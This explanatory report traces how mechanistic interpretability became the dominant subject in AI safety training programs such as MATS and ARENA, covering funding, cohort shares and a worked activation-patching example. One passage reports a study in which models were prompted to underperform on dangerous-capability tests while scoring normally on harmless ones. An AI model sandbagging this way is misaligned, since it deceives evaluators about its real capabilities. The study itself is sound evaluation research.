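# Mechanistic interpretability as the main entry route into AI safety training programs

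## What the training programs are, who pays for them and what they teach

AI safety training programs are fellowships and short courses that prepare people for research on reducing the risks of artificial intelligence. The best-known ones started in 2021 and 2022, rely mainly on philanthropic grants, and admit students, software engineers and researchers from other fields. For several years, their participants' projects were most often about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. At MATS, the largest of the fellowships, about half of the closing talks in early 2024 were about interpretability.

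### AI safety research and interpretability

AI safety research covers several kinds of technical work. Some researchers study alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Others build evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Others look for ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they could cause if alignment fails. Some work is more theoretical and closer to mathematics and philosophy, and policy research is a related field. The people who run the training programs are mostly concerned with catastrophic risks.

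Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour, usually by studying its internals. It is needed because a training process, not a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers in a neural network. The process adjusts them until the network's outputs score well, but it doesn't explain what they do. A developer can see a language model answer a question correctly without knowing whether it recalled the answer, worked it out or took a shortcut that will fail on other questions.

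Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of this research that tries to identify the internal components and computations that produce a model's behaviour. In a paper that MATS lists among its Winter 2023–24 cohort's work, Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues describe it as "techniques for reverse engineering model weights into human-interpretable algorithms". Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

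Another paper from that cohort gives an idea of the daily work. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda wanted to trace computations through a type of layer where this is hard because so many units are active at once. They trained a substitute for the layer, which they called a transcoder. It is wider than the original and imitates its outputs, but only a few of its units are active on any one input. With transcoders, they could pick out small circuits, sets of connected components that together carry out a task. They used the method to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, handles "greater than" comparisons, such as completing the end date of a war with a year later than the start.

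Interpretability in the broad sense can include projects that don't examine a model's internal components. Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, offered fellows in 2026 a choice of methods that included reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and editing it to see what changes. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists this work under interpretability. The definition affects the statistics, because some counts of trainees' projects use the broad category and others only the mechanistic branch.

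Work on evaluations is quite different. Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, also in the Winter 2023–24 cohort, prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. The prompting experiment, which needed only the models' answers, showed that a developer or a model could make a system look safer than it is.

### Mentored fellowships

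A mentored fellowship is a funded program in which a newcomer spends several months doing research under an experienced researcher. MATS, originally short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars, began in late 2021 as a six-week trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, with one mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Each participant finished by writing an explanation and extension of an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum. The founding announcement, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, gave the goal as increasing the number of people who work on alignment theory, so the program's later emphasis on interpretability was a departure from the original plan.

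The first full-scale program followed in 2022, with five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, California. It had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. For its fifth round, in winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants as fellows (then called scholars). Almost half were students, and 28% had a PhD or were working on one. MATS reports 98 fellows for summer 2025 and planned for 120 in summer 2026.

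| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 |

The number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows, from about one mentor for every four fellows to nearly one per fellow. MATS also added a third yearly cohort. Its first autumn program ran from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and the next winter program starts in January 2027.

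Fellows work in streams, each made up of one mentor or a small group of mentors and the fellows they supervise. A stream normally has a single research agenda, with shared questions and methods. Applicants apply to particular streams, so their subject is largely settled at admission. The main phase is full time and lasts ten to twelve weeks. Mentors meet their fellows for at least an hour a week, and a research manager on the MATS staff checks on progress and helps with whatever is holding a project up. Halfway through, fellows traditionally submit a research plan, which in the winter of 2023–24 had to name a specific risk from AI and explain how the project would reduce it. At the end, fellows present their results and can apply for an extension, which now lasts six to twelve months.

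MATS has made its terms more generous. In the winter of 2023–24, fellows received $4,800 a month, along with housing, office space and reimbursement for travel and computing. The summer 2026 program offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. For summer 2027, MATS has raised the stipend to $19,200 and the computing budget to $24,000.

Formal teaching takes up little of a fellowship. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS held twelve seminars with guest speakers, a few workshops, and seven weekly discussions of questions such as how hard alignment is and what the AI companies are doing. The median fellow went to four of the seven discussions. Mechanistic interpretability involved more teaching, because Nanda ran a remote course of about five weeks before the main program. He did live research demonstrations, lectured on core techniques and assigned papers for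 reading groups. One of the discussion topics was whether mechanistic interpretability is useful. The last two weeks were a research sprint in pairs, and Nanda chose his fellows mainly on their performance in it. He admitted 30 people to the course and took 10 into the main program. Another 14 sat in on the course, knowing they could not go on to the main program. No other stream had its own preparatory course that winter, so counting only fellows understates how many people were taught interpretability relative to other subjects.

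### Bootcamps

A bootcamp is a course of days or weeks that teaches technical skills through exercises, often with a short project at the end. Participants do not need a research question or a mentor, and many later apply for fellowships. The main example is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, whose recent rounds have lasted four or five weeks in London. Its participants write code for most of the day. They build and train small neural networks, assemble a transformer (the design behind current language models) from its parts, and then study mechanistic interpretability, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations. Interpretability is one large part of this broader syllabus, which aims to train engineers for technical jobs in alignment.

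Redwood Research, a safety organisation in Berkeley, ran a course of this type in 2022, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), and ARENA later built on its exercises. ML4Good, which began in France, runs shorter camps of about ten days in several countries for people at an earlier stage.

### Who pays

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, has paid for most of this training. Coefficient Giving (2025) credits its work so far to a partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Older grants carry the old name, and Good Ventures lists many of the same grants in its database.

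Open Philanthropy's support for MATS began with $195,000 for the Stanford trial in November 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records a grant of $1,008,127 in April 2022 for the second cohort. For the third, in November 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $2,047,268 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that handled MATS's finances until 2024, and $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, a partner charity. For the fourth, in June 2023, it gave $1,240,840 through AI Safety Support and $428,942 through BERI. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records another $245,000 in April 2023 for the London company Conjecture to collaborate on the program.

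For the winter of 2023–24, Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* records a grant of $2,641,368 to BERI, and Open Philanthropy gave $732,631 to AI Safety Support, which paid the fellows' stipends. The second grant is close to the $756,000 it would take to pay 63 people $30 an hour for ten 40-hour weeks. These two grants bring the total for MATS's first five rounds to about $10.1 million.

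The funding was still too small for MATS to take all the fellows that mentors wanted that winter, even though it had already cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30, which made room for about 18 more people. Besides Open Philanthropy, MATS thanked DALHAP Investments and many donors on Manifund, an online platform for funding charitable projects. It singled out Tristan Hume, one of the people Manifund gives a budget to distribute as they see fit.

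Open Philanthropy made larger grants for the sixth and seventh rounds together, giving $2,381,609 in May 2024 (*AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*) and $3,382,029 in June (*MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*). MATS became an independent charity around this time and began to publish its donations. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, it received about $6.2 million in cash in 2024, including about $4.0 million from Coefficient Giving. Another $1.5 million came through BERI, which had been holding Open Philanthropy grants for MATS, so the funder's share that year was probably higher. In 2025 the total was $20.9 million, about 96% of it from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures. Other donors over the two years included Founders Pledge ($584,000) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($289,000). The only donations listed from AI companies are computing credits and software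 access, such as $35,000 worth from Anthropic and $120,000 worth from OpenAI.

When MATS co-director Ryan Kidd was raising money for the 2026 programs, he said MATS was well funded by Coefficient Giving and put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800.

ARENA's grants are smaller but rose even more steeply. The first, in February 2023, was for $18,800, and Open Philanthropy described it as help for people who wanted to improve their machine learning skills. Later that year, Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture $223,569 to host the course and AI Safety Support $146,165 towards it. It also lists a grant of £100,000 ($127,350) for November 2023. Good Ventures lists a further $318,272 for July 2024 and $1,037,061 for January 2025. Open Philanthropy also funds similar programs, including $2,344,072 for the 2025 AI fellowships at ERA in Cambridge, England.

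These grants paid for whole cohorts or courses, not for interpretability in particular. The only subject named in the descriptions of the early MATS grants is "AI alignment". From November 2023 the descriptions read "AI alignment, interpretability, and governance", which reflects what MATS had come to teach but sets no quota for any subject. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*, a $660,000 grant from December 2024, also covered research costs for the Winter 2024–25 cohort's projects regardless of topic.

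That rules out the simplest explanation for interpretability's large share, that a donor ordered it, but funders could still have influenced it less directly. MATS chose its mentors before its fellows, and it acknowledged that the size of its budget depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. Funders also judged individual projects after the main program ended. In 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker for work on catastrophic risks, paid for extensions for 30 of the 42 fellows who asked.

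One program's choice of subject could affect the wider field because the field was so small. MATS estimated in 2024 that about 500 people worked on technical AI safety, so a single cohort of 63 equaled about an eighth of that number, and there were two cohorts a year. If most newcomers learned research by doing interpretability, many of the field's future staff, mentors and founders would start there. This raises the question of whether the route built a good research workforce or a lopsided one.

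## How large a share interpretability had by early 2024

Interpretability made up between about a third and just over half of MATS's winter 2023–24 program, depending on the measure. All figures in this table are for the same cohort of 63 fellows.

| What is counted | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closing talks | Interpretability in the broad sense | 52% |
| Fellows' research | Interpretability in the broad sense | 44% |
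| Closing talks | Mechanistic interpretability only | 37% |
| Mentors | Mechanistic interpretability only | about 8 of 23 (35%) |

### Talks, fellows, mentors and applicants

Fellows gave ten-minute talks at a two-day symposium that closed the program, and interpretability filled the whole first day. When MATS sorted the talks by subject, 52% featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. The remaining interpretability talks, about one in seven of all talks, covered other kinds of interpretability.

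MATS later broke down the cohort's research differently, putting 44% under interpretability, 18% under evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, and 17% under oversight and control, leaving 21% for everything else. MATS appears to have counted each fellow under one subject. If so, about 28 of the 63 fellows worked on interpretability.

MATS did not explain the gap between 52% and 44%. The most likely reason is that a talk could count under more than one heading. For example, a talk about detecting deception from a model's internals involves interpretability, but someone choosing a single subject for that fellow might choose oversight. MATS staff members Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) noted that the program had used overlapping categories at its previous symposium, in summer 2023. Joint talks are a less likely explanation. Nanda's ten fellows had entered the main program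 in pairs, and if each pair gave one talk, they would have added only five talks, which would have lowered interpretability's share of the talks.

The mentor figure comes from an informal count by someone who mentored in the next program. The count gives every mentor the same weight, which is a weakness because Nanda was one of 23 mentors, or 4%, but supervised 16% of the fellows. The other 22 mentors averaged between two and three fellows each. Nanda argued that the number of fellows is a much better measure of where a program's resources go, though he added that it is harder for outsiders to work out.

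The number of mentors is unclear. MATS gave it as 20 in its summary of the winter program but also listed 23 by name, 7 from earlier programs and 16 new ones, without explaining the difference. Some mentors worked as a team, including a group from New York University, so the lower number may leave out people who had no fellows of their own. If the 20 included all eight mechanistic interpretability mentors, their share was 40% rather than 35%.

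Deciding who counts as an interpretability mentor also takes some judgment. The person who made the count was listed under interpretability for the next MATS program, but did not consider their own work interpretability in any narrow sense. They said the same of another mentor, Stephen Casper, and described a third mentor's projects as closer to the general science of deep learning.

Applicant counts would show what newcomers hoped to work on, which is a different question. Some people applied to several mentors that winter. Mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%, so demand was very uneven, but these rates do not show any subject's share. MATS said that in the programs that followed, interpretability attracted the most interest of any subject from both applicants and potential mentors.

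The share is highest if it includes everyone who received training, because another 34 people took or sat in on Nanda's preparatory course without joining his stream. If none of them joined a different stream, MATS taught 97 people that winter, and about 62 of them (64%) spent their time on interpretability. However, the course was much shorter than a fellowship. The 44% figure is the most useful for showing what new researchers were working on, because it counts people and appears to count each of them once.

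### The previous MATS cohort and AI Safety Camp

Interpretability did not have such a clear lead six months earlier. In the summer of 2023, MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, and Rocket and colleagues reported that about a third of the final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations, compared with a fifth for mechanistic interpretability. The categories overlapped, and some fellows' work did not appear at the symposium. The fifth covers only mechanistic work, so interpretability as a whole had a larger share and may have rivalled evaluations. Mechanistic interpretability alone rose from about 20% of projects in that cohort to 37% of talks in the next.

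Cohorts this small can change quickly. A single stream of ten fellows, like Nanda's, accounts for 16 percentage points. Only 6 of the 15 summer mentors returned for the winter, and fellows mostly work on their mentors' subjects. The winter figure therefore can't be assumed to be typical of MATS's first two years, and two points are too few to establish a trend.

These shares are also an imperfect record of what fellows wanted. In the summer survey, only about a quarter of fellows said they had total creative control over the direction of their research. Another quarter chose a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest were somewhere in between. Fellows who applied to an interpretability mentor had already made a choice, but the final count of projects also reflects the mentors' own plans and MATS's selection of mentors.

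AI Safety Camp is a useful comparison because people propose their own projects and the camp helps them recruit a small team. *AISC 2024 Project Summaries* (Nicky Pochinkov, 2023) describes 29 proposals for the 2024 camp. Five (17%) name mechanistic interpretability as their method or subject. One aimed to describe all the abilities of some very small language models trained on children's stories. Another planned a shared software library so that researchers would not have to keep rebuilding the same tools.

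Here too, the share is much larger under the broad definition. Four more proposals would probe, summarise or steer a model's activations, which are the values its internal units take on a given input. Including them brings the total to nine, or 31%. The camp also accepted five proposals that were not technical research, including a news website, a study of campaigns to write to members of the US Congress, and an online conference. Without these five, mechanistic interpretability makes up 21% of the rest, and interpretability in the broad sense 38%.

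These shares count proposals rather than people. The five mechanistic projects had about 20 advertised places in total, and the camp had 159 participants, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, so the mechanistic branch probably had no larger a share of the people than of the proposals. The camp was less concentrated on interpretability than MATS was that winter, but a newcomer looking for technical work would still have found interpretability or something close to it in more than a third of the projects on offer.

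### Compared with the whole field

A large share in training programs would be unremarkable if interpretability had a similar share of the field's jobs. The most detailed list for checking this is in Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). It covers 70 organisations that do technical AI safety work, and McAleese categorised each one and estimated its full-time staff. The 67 organisations that were still active had about 604 staff. Ten of these organisations are in the interpretability category, with 122 staff, or 20% of the total.

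That figure is for 2025, and the field had changed since the MATS winter program. Six of the ten interpretability organisations were founded in 2024, including the company Goodfire, with 29 staff, and the research group Transluce, with 15. Excluding every organisation founded in 2024 or later leaves 522 staff, of whom 65, or 12%, are at interpretability organisations. This is only a rough estimate for early 2024, because the staff numbers for the older organisations are from 2025.

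A bigger problem is that all of an organisation's safety staff are counted under one category. All 40 of the safety staff attributed to Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, although the company also does other kinds of safety research. Google DeepMind's 30 count as miscellaneous, although Nanda's interpretability team is there. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London group that McAleese classed under evaluations, also had interpretability teams in 2023. If every safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI and Apollo is counted under interpretability, which is certainly an overcount, its share rises to 31% of the 2025 total, or 25% without the newer organisations.

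McAleese estimated the staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, using what he called an intuitive guess. Readers thought his numbers for the big AI companies were too low, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. But an undercount would have to be very large to close the gap. For interpretability to reach 44% of the 2025 field under McAleese's categories, Anthropic alone would need nearly 300 interpretability researchers instead of 40.

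So MATS's winter cohort was more concentrated on interpretability than the field, probably by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5. The same was not true of evaluations. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 map of the field, gives an estimate of 13 full-time staff on evaluations at the Alignment Research Center and about 50 elsewhere, which is about 13% of the roughly 500 technical researchers that MATS believed the field had. Evaluations made up 18% of MATS fellows' research, but that category also included demonstrations.

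The gap could reflect interpretability's growth. Training programs prepare people for the jobs of the next few years, so a growing subject should have a larger share of trainees than of established staff. The organisations founded in 2024 fit this explanation, since 57 of their 83 staff work at interpretability groups. But interpretability's share of the field in 2025 was still less than half its share of MATS fellows' research in early 2024.

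### Bootcamps and hackathons

The MATS shares and the list of camp proposals come from organisers' records of particular cohorts. The evidence about shorter programs is thinner, and much of it comes from Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety with the French group EffiSciences. He collected several figures in 2023 while arguing that too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability.

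Segerie reported that of the 16 final projects in the ARENA round that ended in June 2023, 14 (88%) were about interpretability. In its own review of the round, ARENA acknowledged that mechanistic interpretability had taken up a very large fraction of the time spent on alignment research agendas, and said that the course could be a lot more balanced. Participants, who chose their projects after the taught chapters, gave their best ratings to the chapter on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, and rated the later chapters on reinforcement learning and on training large models lower.

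The number is weaker evidence of what these people went on to do, because the projects lasted only a few days or weeks and came from a single round of one course. The organiser of the round objected to Segerie's use of it, because the projects were meant to give participants engineering practice and experience of group work. The original plan had not required them to be about safety. According to the organiser, participants were drawn to mechanistic interpretability because they had spent so much time around people who were doing it. The course took place in MATS's London office, where other alignment researchers worked. By the end, some participants had a higher opinion of mechanistic interpretability and others had a lower one, while their opinion of technical safety research in general had more consistently improved. One participant soon joined a team at OpenAI that evaluates dangerous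 capabilities.

Segerie's second figure compares attendance at hackathons, short events at which small teams carry out a research project, often over a weekend. He reported that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons tended to draw 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical ones. The comparison used data from Esben Kran of Apart and left out a hackathon on governance. The two decimal places suggest more precision than is justified without the number of events and the attendance at each.

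Two events support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Apart Research's *The Interpretability Hackathon*, which Nanda co-hosted, drew 25 entries, while its hackathon on testing AI systems drew 11 projects from 34 participants. The interpretability event therefore had 2.3 times as many entries, and it would have had 2.3 times as many participants if the teams were of similar size. Some of the difference may be due to having a well-known researcher as co-host rather than to the subject.

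The ratio also doesn't give interpretability's share of participants, which depends on how many of Apart's technical hackathons were about it. If half were, a ratio of 3.12 would mean that interpretability hackathons attracted 76% of all participants. If a quarter were, the figure would be 51%. The ratio is better evidence of demand, since people who could spend a weekend on any of several safety subjects were more likely to turn up for interpretability.

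There is no count for the ML4Good bootcamps. Segerie wrote that the students at the three most recent camps had all started out interested in interpretability, which he called "a very powerful attractor". He was well placed to notice this, but he had also helped to cause it. He had enough material on interpretability for ten hours of classes, and he said he had directed too many people towards the subject. His account is believable as a description of the mood at three camps, but it doesn't show how many of the students would have chosen interpretability under a different teacher, or how many were still working on it a year later.

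## Why interpretability is cheap to teach and easy to start

Interpretability is practical to teach because a beginner can run a real experiment on the inside of a language model in an afternoon, using free software, a free online notebook and a tutorial that includes the code. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, listed low computing needs, good teaching resources and intellectual appeal among Nanda's reasons for thinking that mechanistic interpretability was too popular relative to other alignment research. Low costs can't fully explain its lead, however, because evaluations are just as cheap to start and some interpretability tools are extremely expensive to build.

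### Computing power and access to models

Many beginners' exercises use GPT-2 small, the early OpenAI model that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda studied with transcoders. It has about 124 million parameters, or weights, and each takes up 4 bytes in the usual format. That comes to 496 million bytes, or about 0.5 GB, which fits easily in a laptop's memory. (Some tutorials give the size as 80 million parameters, apparently because they leave out the tables that turn words into lists of numbers.)

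Many interpretability experiments run the network without training it. Training GPT-2 small by the usual method would take about four times as much memory for the parameters alone, because the computer must also store a correction for each parameter and two running averages of past corrections.

Larger models cost more to study. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up 36 GB of memory at 4 bytes per parameter, or 18 GB at 2 bytes, which is too much for most laptops. Nanda advises newcomers to start on Google Colab, which runs notebooks on Google's computers, and then learn to rent a GPU, because Colab soon becomes limiting.

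Interpretability research also requires access to a model's weights. Developers have published the weights of GPT-2 and many newer models, including Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. With TransformerLens, a free programming library that Nanda created, a user can load any of more than 40 open models with one line of code, then read or overwrite almost any internal value while the model runs. According to its documentation, the aim is to keep the gap between an idea and its result as small as possible, "to make it easy for research to feel like play".

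OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders can test these models through a paid interface but can't look inside them. Interpretability trainees therefore usually work on smaller or weaker models, and their findings may not carry over to the models that safety researchers worry about most.

### A beginner's experiment: activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find out which parts of a network carry a particular piece of information. The experimenter copies activations from one run of the model into another and measures how the output changes.

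The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues' *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study by researchers at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. They examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* turns part of this work into a tutorial. It uses pairs of prompts like these:

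- Clean prompt: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The next word should be "Mary".
- Corrupted prompt: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to". The next word should be "John".

The two prompts differ by only one word. *How to think about activation patching* explains that the model does most of the same processing on both, so comparing them can isolate the part that depends on which name appears twice.

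The model computes a score, called a logit, for every word or word fragment that could come next. Subtracting John's logit from Mary's shows which name the model favours and how strongly. The experiment then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the difference in logits.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved value from the clean run.
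4. Calculate how far this moved the output towards the clean result.

The last step uses a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Suppose the three runs gave these values:

| Run | Mary's logit minus John's | Which name is more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | Mary, by 55 to 1 |
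| Corrupted | −2 | John, by 7 to 1 |
| Corrupted, with one activation patched | 2.5 | Mary, by 12 to 1 |

The score is then (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

In the TransformerLens tutorial, the average difference over eight prompts is 3.55 for the clean runs and −3.55 for the corrupted ones. The second is the negative of the first because the corrupted set contains the same eight sentences with each pair swapped. The tutorial first patches the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and each prompt has 15 tokens (words or other units of text), so this takes 180 patches.

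In the early layers, patching at the second mention of a name almost completely restores the right answer, and patching anywhere else has very little effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the last word of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The tutorial then patches each of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words. Three heads in layers 7 and 8 appear to move this information, and three in earlier layers appear to detect the repeated name.

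Each patch needs one run of the model, which takes little compute at this size but adds up in larger models. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a shortcut that estimates the effect of every patch from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation normally used in training. Nanda estimates that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would be about 30,000 times faster with this shortcut in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. The shortcut's estimates are reasonably good for single heads but poor for the whole residual stream.

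### What a recovery score of 0.75 means

In the example with a score of 0.75, replacing one activation moved the logit difference three-quarters of the way back to its clean value. The experimenter changed nothing else, so this is evidence of causation, not just correlation. The activation must carry information about which name to predict.

The same information passes through many layers, and patching any one of them can give a score near 1. The scores for different activations can therefore add up to far more than 1, so the score doesn't mean that three-quarters of the computation happens at that point.

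The recovery score also depends on the unit of measurement. If only the two names are considered, the probability of "Mary" in the example is 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 92% after the patch. Those probabilities give a recovery score of 0.93 instead of 0.75. Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that results are sensitive to choices like this, and they recommended using the difference in logits.

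Even that measure can mislead. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that a patch can raise the score just by damaging the model. If a patch in the example erased the model's preference between the names, the difference would go from −2 to 0 and the score would be 0.33, even though the patch had restored no useful information. Checking each name's logit separately helps catch this.

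The patch also shows only what is sufficient to restore the answer, not what is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two simple circuits. If either of two components can supply the answer, restoring one is enough, but removing one does no harm. If the model needs both, removing either breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. A researcher therefore has to patch in both directions, from clean to corrupted and from corrupted to clean. This matters in the real model, where Wang and colleagues found backup heads that start copying the right name only when researchers disable the usual ones.

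The experiment also doesn't show what the model does with the information. The heads in layers 7 and 8 might pass on the fact that "John" is a repeated name, or they might pass on the name "John" and leave later heads to rule it out. Nanda points out that the patching result fits both accounts. Nor does the result show how the model recognises that a name should come next, because that is the same in both prompts. And eight similar sentences can't show how the model handles other kinds of text.

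Wang and colleagues went much further than the tutorial, identifying 26 attention heads in seven groups and tracing the connections between them. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. But their explanation of how it did so failed the hardest of their own tests, and they left most of the model's other layers for later work. A beginner can reproduce the outline of their result in an afternoon, but a well-supported explanation takes far longer.

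### Prior knowledge and teaching material

In his guide to entering the field, Nanda assumes basic Python and some machine learning. He treats linear algebra as the most important mathematics and also recommends the basics of probability, information theory and calculus. He told Wiblin that some mathematically minded people wrongly think they need a mathematics degree first. There is little advanced theory to learn because researchers don't yet have a good theory of how neural networks work.

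The guide, which Nanda updated in September 2025, sets out three stages. Newcomers spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and then move to sprints of one or two weeks, continuing only the projects that go well. In the first month, they should learn to code a small transformer and to use activation patching, linear probes and ready-made sparse autoencoders. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into simpler parts.

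Beginners also don't need to write much code. *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* shows them how to use patching to follow a character's surname through a model. They run the model on a text about Alex Hart and on one with the surname Carroll, and copy activations between the two runs.

ARENA has the most complete set of exercises. Its eighth round, in May and June 2026, began with an optional week on neural networks, followed by one week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, one on reinforcement learning, one on evaluations and a final project week. The ninth round, in October and November 2026, also began with the optional week. The exercises and solutions are free online, so people can use them without attending. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) reported that users of the code-sharing site GitHub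 had copied the course 777 times by August 2026. That is far more than the number of people who attend a round, though a copy doesn't show that anyone finished an exercise.

The course has kept up with changes in the field. *Intro to superposition and sparse autoencoders colab* describes a major expansion of the exercises on sparse autoencoders in October 2024. In 2026 the course added material on linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, and an attribution graph maps how internal features combine to produce an output. *New ARENA material* also describes a new chapter on alignment science, in which students trace which sentences in a model's reasoning affect its answer, or build an AI agent that tests another model for bad behaviour. Each exercise set takes a day or two.

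Papers with public code are much easier to turn into exercises. *How ARENA course material gets made* uses the Mary and John task as one of its case studies and advises course writers not to start from scratch. Once a paper has become an exercise, more people know the task, and later researchers have more results to compare with their own. *Interpretability in the Wild* came out in 2022, and the task was still in use in May 2026, when *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study what happens inside GPT-2 small when it answers incorrectly. One reason for choosing the task was the existing literature on its circuit.

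Newcomers also had plenty of problems to choose from. Nanda published a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability, which he promoted to people with no research experience. David Bau's research group offers smaller challenges in *Mech Interp Puzzles*. Participants get small trained networks and a starter notebook, and try to work out the method each network has learned, such as how it counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten.

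These resources can keep a topic easy to start on even after experienced researchers have moved on. Nanda used to recommend studying small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks as a first project. By 2025 he had stopped recommending it as research because he doubted that further findings would apply to real language models. But he told Wiblin that some people were still doing the kind of work that had been popular three years earlier.

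### Time to a first result and supervision

Beginners can quickly see whether their patching code ran and whether the score changed. Nanda suggests aiming for a new graph every few minutes when experiments are short, so people can practise writing, running and correcting experiments many times in a week. Learning to choose good research questions takes much longer because a researcher may not find out for months whether an idea was any good.

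As an entrance test, Nanda asked applicants to his MATS stream to spend about 10 hours on an interpretability problem and write up what they found. This was feasible partly because applicants could download a model and the tools for free. In a research agenda without shared tools, they might spend much of that time setting up.

However, quick results may not be new. Nanda has advised against projects that only identify another circuit like the Mary and John one, because researchers have already done this many times. A new project has to use the circuit to reveal something less obvious about the model. Beginners can still learn from finding another circuit, but it is less likely to lead directly to a paper.

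Public material reduces the supervision beginners need, because a student with a working solution doesn't need a mentor to explain each line of code. Lectures and exercises can also serve many more people than individual research supervision. Nanda's preparatory course at MATS, for example, reached more than four times as many people as he supervised in the main program.

Supervision becomes more important once students have to interpret their results. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a well-known study in which Bau's group used activation patching and then edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to reach the tower, the edited model gave directions to Rome. Nanda said the edit had added a signal strong enough to override the stored fact rather than replacing it. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would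 answer "Rome". If experienced researchers can misread a result like this, beginners need someone to challenge their explanations as well as their code.

### The cost of sparse autoencoders

Some interpretability methods take more resources than patching. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. They have to train the autoencoder separately, usually on activations from a huge amount of text.

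*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a Google DeepMind team, including Nanda, trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The team used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Wiblin summarises this as "GPT-3-level compute", which is several times too high if taken literally, but the actual amount was still far beyond a training program's budget. A single A100, a common data-centre chip, would take about 13 years at half its peak speed to do a fifth of GPT-3's training.

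The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, or 22.5 million GB. Every token produces 3,584 numbers at each point they studied in the residual stream of the 9-billion-parameter model. Storing these at 4 bytes each for 8 billion tokens takes about 115,000 GB for each point, and the team collected activations from three places in every layer.

Most trainees avoid these costs because DeepMind released the finished autoencoders for free. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) used 26 of them to study whether a model plans ahead. Its experiments took 250 hours of chip time in total, or about two and a half days on a four-chip machine. Other developers have released autoencoders too, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested ready-made ones for GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

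Training a single autoencoder also takes little compute. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), it took about 24 hours on one A100. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained some on about 50 million tokens each, compared with 4 to 16 billion for those in Gemma Scope. This much compute is enough to compare training methods, but not to cover every layer of a large model.

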